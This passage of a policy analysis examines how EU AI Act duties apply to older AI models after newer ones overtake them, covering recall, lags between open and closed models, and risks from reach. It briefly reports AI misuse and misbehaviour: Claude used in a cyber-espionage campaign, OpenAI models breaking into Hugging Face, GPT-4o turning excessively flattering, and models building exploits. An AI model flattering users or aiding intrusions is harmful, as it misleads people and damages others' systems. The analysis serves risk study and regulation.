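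Meta may well persuade the Commission that such an old model lacks high-impact capabilities. If it does not, it will owe Article 55 duties for a model that it no longer controls. Some of those duties are still quite practical:

| Task | What the provider can do once others have copies |
|---|---|
| Testing | Run new evaluations on its own copy, including after the kinds of retraining that outsiders use |
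| Incident tracking and reporting | Follow news, police reports, public forums and known malware, and take reports from users; it has no logs from other people's computers |
| Documentation | Keep it current and publish what it learns about the model's limits |
| Warnings and corrections | Publish warnings, filters or a safer version, which nobody has to install |
| Blocking requests or users | Only on services that it runs itself |
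| Removing a dangerous ability | Only from its own copy and from later releases |
| Keeping the weights secret | Impossible |

The Code's security measures stop applying once a model's weights are published, but Meta has not signed the Code. It would have to argue directly that "adequate" protection under Article 55 means very little for weights that anyone can download. That argument is convincing about theft but less convincing about tampering, because an intruder who replaced the file on the official download page could spread a sabotaged model under Meta's name. Meta can still reduce that risk by protecting the page and publishing a digital fingerprint of the genuine file.

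The reporting duty could be wide, because many people use modified versions of open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a modifier becomes a provider above the one-third limit of about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and hardly any modifier will use that many. If a small firm's adapted version contributes to a death, the firm is therefore probably not a provider with reporting duties under Article 55. Meta would be the only company in a position to report the model's involvement, even if it had never heard of the firm.

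It is also unclear when monitoring ends, because the Code's definition does not specify who must stop making the model available. Meta could remove its download page, but other sites and cloud services might continue to offer the model. If only the provider's own supply counts, a signatory could end monitoring by removing its download link, without reducing the number of people who use the model. But monitoring a popular model might never end if supply by others counts too.

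The first reading fits the word "retirement" better, since retiring a model is normally the provider's decision. It also leaves some oversight in place, because incident tracking covers the model's lifecycle, which includes use by others. After removing the download link, a signatory could stop inviting outside evaluators to study the model but would still have to watch for serious incidents.

Because a provider can do little after releasing a model's weights, the important decision comes before release. The Code requires safeguards that suit how a signatory distributes its model and that withstand attempts to remove them through further training. It also requires a safety margin to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment and for people disabling its safeguards. It suggests keeping the weights private at first and widening access gradually as evidence comes in. If a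 provider misjudges the margin for a closed model, it can correct the mistake quickly after release.

### What an order to withdraw or recall could achieve

The European Commission says its strongest power is to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a closed model, such an order could work almost immediately, as a US case shows. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued the same day, explained that the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

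That was an export control order under US law, and a Commission order would apply only to the EU market. But the provider would cut off access in the same way, because customers reach a closed model through computers that the provider or its partners control. Access can also be restored, as Anthropic's deprecations page now lists both models as active.

An order of this kind would not require deleting the weights, because the Act's list of measures does not include deletion. A signatory would therefore still have to protect a withdrawn model, and could still use it internally if it had found the risks of doing so acceptable.

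For an open-weight model, withdrawal could stop the provider from offering the weights and running the model for customers. Large repositories and cloud companies might then remove their copies, out of caution or at the provider's request. That would make the model harder to find and less attractive to businesses. But the power is directed at providers, and in the Commission's view, the model's provider does not include a website that only hosts the file or a company that has only lightly adapted the model.

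Recall would achieve less, because the provider usually does not know who has the weights and has no way to disable them. It could publish a notice, contact the companies it knows have copies and offer a replacement, but people who want the model for an attack would ignore the notice. A court would be unlikely to uphold a fine for failing to retrieve copies that nobody can trace, although it might uphold one for not trying.

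Timing therefore matters much more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If the Commission acted within hours of a release, it might prevent most of the copies from being made, but it would probably need at least several days to establish that an order was necessary. An order on Llama 3.1 405B in 2027 would mainly affect companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators, who are probably not the users the Commission would be worried about.

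## Whether the risk falls when a model is overtaken

Whether an older model becomes less dangerous when newer models overtake it is a factual question that underlies the legal arguments. If the danger does fall, there is a good reason to end or ease the provider's duties. Otherwise, the case for easing them has to rest on something else, such as cost.

*CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating AI risk, defines risk as the amount of harm to expect from an AI system's behaviour over a given period. On this definition, a model's risk varies with what it can do, who uses it, how they run it and how well other people can protect themselves. A competitor's new release does not change what the older model can do, but it can change how much difference that model makes, because anyone who wants to do harm may now have a better tool.

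### How much an older model adds

Suppose an attacker wants help breaking into a company's network. In October 2025, a filter on the 2025 model might have kept the attacker from the best help available. By 2027, the attacker can download a more capable model and run it privately. The filter still works, but it prevents much less harm. The 2025 model's marginal risk has therefore fallen without any change to the model itself.

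*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to new releases. An open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. For an old closed model, the argument depends on how quickly open-weight models catch up, which several organisations have measured.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long it had been since the leading model was no better. The test was lenient because it counted an open-weight model as level even if that model came out ahead in only 5% of the resampled versions of the data. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public ones from private ones, whose contents developers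 cannot see.

The best evidence on cyber-attacks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports tests on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by China's Z.ai in June 2026, matched closed models from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a later measurement with GLM-5.3, the next version.

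| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 if the open model must score strictly higher |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
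| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall abilities | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The lower figures may be too low. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, which would explain the larger gap on private ones. Closed labs also do not always release their best models.

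Even a ten-month lag is short compared with the Act's timetable. On these figures, a closed model among the best on 1 October 2025 had an open-weight equal by about August 2026, and models released before August 2025 had one by about June 2026. Epoch AI's index is consistent with this. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scores 152, ahead of o3 (147), Gemini 2.5 Pro (147) and Claude Opus 4 (143), although the margins of error overlap.

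The compute presumption does not follow these scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and that the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24. The presumption therefore covers GPT-4, whose original 2023 version scores 126, but not K2.5, which scores 148.

The added-risk argument is strongest for cyber-attacks, where testers compared the relevant skills directly. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a general index is a poor guide to laboratory work and AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities. The added risk also depends on whether models will help with harmful requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits (ways to use a security flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the US comparison models. An old closed model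 that still refuses such requests adds even less risk when a downloadable model answers them.

### Where the added-risk argument breaks down

Some AI companies already use a version of this argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks compared their models' risk with that of competitors' models. A company might then weaken its safeguards because a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones. A provider that removes the safeguards from an overtaken model relies on much the same reasoning.

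For deliberate misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know that the other model can help them, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt all three conditions. An inexperienced attacker may choose the better-known model. An open-weight model needs suitable hardware and some skill to set up, whereas a closed one may need only an account. Two models with different strengths can also do more together than either can alone.

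Hardware becomes less of an obstacle for attackers over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. By the time the 2025 model is two years old, an attacker could probably run an equally capable model at home.

The argument hardly applies to accidents. If an old model gives someone dangerous medical advice, a better model elsewhere does not help that person. The argument is also weak for loss of control. Williams and colleagues imagine two models that each carry a 1% chance of loss of control. Running both could double the chance, regardless of which scores higher on benchmarks.

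A shifting baseline can also hide a rise in absolute risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but that this baseline could easily let overall risk grow exponentially.

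The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities resembles a post-AI baseline, which measures the risk a model adds to a world that already has other AI models. The argument that an old model adds little risk is fairly strong for a single model and one kind of misuse, once a downloadable model can do the same. It is a poor rule for a whole class of models, because each could be exempted from the duties because the others exist.

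### Whether defences catch up

An old model may also become less dangerous because the systems it could be used to attack are better protected. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

Open-weight models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital can't adapt that fast.

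A test on the Firefox browser gives Papadatos some support. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, had built working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users' browsers. Installing the update closes that hole, but the next set of fixes creates the same opportunity. Better defences reduce the risk from an old model only where they improve faster than new weaknesses appear.

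### Time spent on old models

Regulators and safety teams have limited time, which would be a reason to ease the duties on old models even if the risk from those models never fell. This reason gets stronger as the number of models grows.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold of 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it thought were below it but could not rule out. It searched the releases of companies with enough hardware, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models. Where developers had disclosed too little, it usually estimated training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested such estimates on models with known compute, they were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the status of models near the threshold is uncertain. Newer models had already overtaken some of the 33, including GPT-4 and Inflection-2, a 2023 model exactly at the threshold.

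The best forecast for the EU's threshold is in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They estimated that the compute used for all AI work grows about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

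Kumar and Manning's median forecast was that 165 models would be trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. Most of these would be far from the frontier by then. They also tried a moving threshold that covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

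Raising the threshold once would only temporarily limit the number of models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The uncertainty is large, with 61 models by 2030 in its slow scenario and 528 in its fast one.

These forecasts date from spring 2025. They include retired models and some that nobody has offered in the EU, but leave out versions that other companies have modified, some of which the Act may cover. Still, they make it plausible that old models in the class will soon outnumber new ones several times over. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so if the class reached 165 models, there would be four or five for each staff member.

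That is a good argument for setting priorities, but a weaker one for ending the duties. The AI Office can choose not to review an old model while its provider still has to report a death linked to the model or protect its weights. Ending the duties would also save the provider time, although the Code already reduces much of that work for signatories.

### Abilities that last and grow

A model that could help with a dangerous task in 2025 can still do so in 2027. Companies' own safety rules mostly reflect this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that they usually set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. Williams and colleagues recount that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards while it was still determining whether the model had passed such a threshold. Whether the model had passed it does not depend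 on which models are released later.

In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of the operations in a large cyber-espionage campaign, according to the summary page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Newer models have overtaken the Claude models of that time, but an attacker who got past an older model's safeguards could presumably use it the same way again. However, the campaign did not involve a model that had already been overtaken, and it does not show that such a model would add much risk now that other models can do the same.

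A model can also do more than it could at launch without any change to its parameters, for example if it is allowed to use more computation on a task. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, explains that longer searches, more tool calls and extra rounds of self-correction keep improving a fixed model's performance. What the model learned in training limits these gains.

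*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on cyber tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When testers let it retry the tasks it had failed, this time with a budget of 10 million tokens, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. The same page reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024, so the increase equals about ten months of progress at the frontier. This estimate probably overstates the benefit of the larger budget, because retrying only the failed tasks can raise a score but never lower it.

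Low prices make this kind of effort easier. A 100-million-token attack attempt on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a less advanced open-weight model. An attacker may prefer the cheaper model because it allows dozens of attempts for the price of one.

Better software around a model, called a scaffold, can also improve its performance. A scaffold might divide a task into steps, give the model tools and check its answers. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), one AI model builds a scaffold for another. The builder gets a random 2% of the test cases, analyzes the other model's failures and refines the scaffold before the final evaluation on four benchmarks. Research like this suggests that newer models could be used to improve the performance of older ones.

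Further training can change a model more deeply. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scores 133 on Epoch AI's index. DeepSeek trained it further to make its reasoning model R1, whose May 2025 version scores 142. This nine-point gain is slightly larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, and Epoch AI's estimates imply that it took only about a fifth more training compute. Under the Guidelines, V3 and R1 would normally count as one model.

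Later versions of a model do not always score higher. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 122 on the same index, below the original's 126, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Safeguards can also weaken over time because researchers and attackers keep finding new ways around them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that improved reasoning makes misuse more practical if the model is easy to manipulate. It concludes that a comparison at release is not enough to tell how much harm a model could do later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

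More computation and better scaffolds also help newer models, so they will seldom make an old model one of the most advanced again. But its rank may matter less to the risk of a weapon or a serious cyber-attack than whether it can now complete a step that it failed in 2025.

The published measurements don't show how any particular model's risk changes with age. To find out, testers would have to repeat the same dangerous-capability tests every year on one unchanged model, with its safeguards on and using the newest tools. The studies of open-weight models mostly compare different models, and benchmark scores measure ability rather than harm. Companies could run the yearly tests themselves, but they differ in how often they promise evaluations in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

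### Risks that grow with the number of users

Some risks depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the six expert reports that the Commission presented in October 2025, describes how these risks arise. A chat assistant influences what its users read and believe. A slight political or cultural bias may do no noticeable harm in one conversation, but over millions it can shift public debate or reinforce a prejudice.

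This can happen even when a model is not near the frontier. Röttger and colleagues think any reasonably capable language model can have such biases, and that the harm comes more from ordinary use than from misuse. They consider these risks less severe than those of frontier capabilities, because reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. But they think the harm is almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

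Harm from emotional dependence and bad health advice can also grow after a model is overtaken, if the model becomes cheaper and gains users. Williams and colleagues expect harm to users' mental health to increase with the number of people exposed.

GPT-4o is an example of a widely used model that had a fault after others had overtaken it. In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, although o3 was already available. On Epoch AI's index, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129, against 147 for o3. The faulty version was newer and may have been more capable, but the fault reached so many people because GPT-4o was the default.

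A model can also lose its reach quickly. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of these users were strongly attached to it, so their risk of dependence may have remained high even as the risk to society as a whole fell.

### Designating an older model for its reach

Annex XIII gives the Commission a way to apply the Article 55 duties to an overtaken model that many people use. Röttger and colleagues quote the two most relevant criteria. The Commission must consider the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Annex presumes a high impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, which is probably not many for a model that a large cloud service sells. Even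 then, the Commission must weigh the criteria and decide whether to classify the model as posing systemic risk.

The Annex also lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data and the training compute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* sets out. None of these falls as a model ages, though all may look modest next to those of newer models. In its general FAQ, the European Commission accepts that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding. A model can gain reach and scaffolding after newer models have overtaken it.

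A provider could object that bias in a popular model is not a systemic risk. Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues stress that risks from a model's reach can arise without a highly capable model. They point to recital 111, which treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. The Commission probably has the better argument, since its power to designate models for their impact would be of little use if only frontier capabilities counted. But the provider could still raise the objection when deciding which risks Article 55 requires it to assess.

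The usual safety work may not suit these risks either. Röttger and colleagues note that finding and reducing them takes different methods from those used for dangerous capabilities. For example, an evaluation of whether a model can help with a cyber-attack will not detect a political slant. The Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, which covers part of the problem, but a model can also mislead people without anyone intending it.

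To apply the criteria, the Commission also needs to know how many people use each model. Companies tend to publish user numbers for a product such as ChatGPT but not for the individual models behind it, and Chapter V does not require them to report these numbers regularly. Röttger and colleagues propose that providers above certain thresholds report the number of users every month. They would count people who interact directly with the model, through a chat interface or an API.

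It would not identify an old model that has few users but helps run a hospital or a power grid, a kind of reach that Röttger and colleagues do not study. The Commission would have to learn of such a model another way, such as through an alert from the scientific panel or a report of a serious incident.
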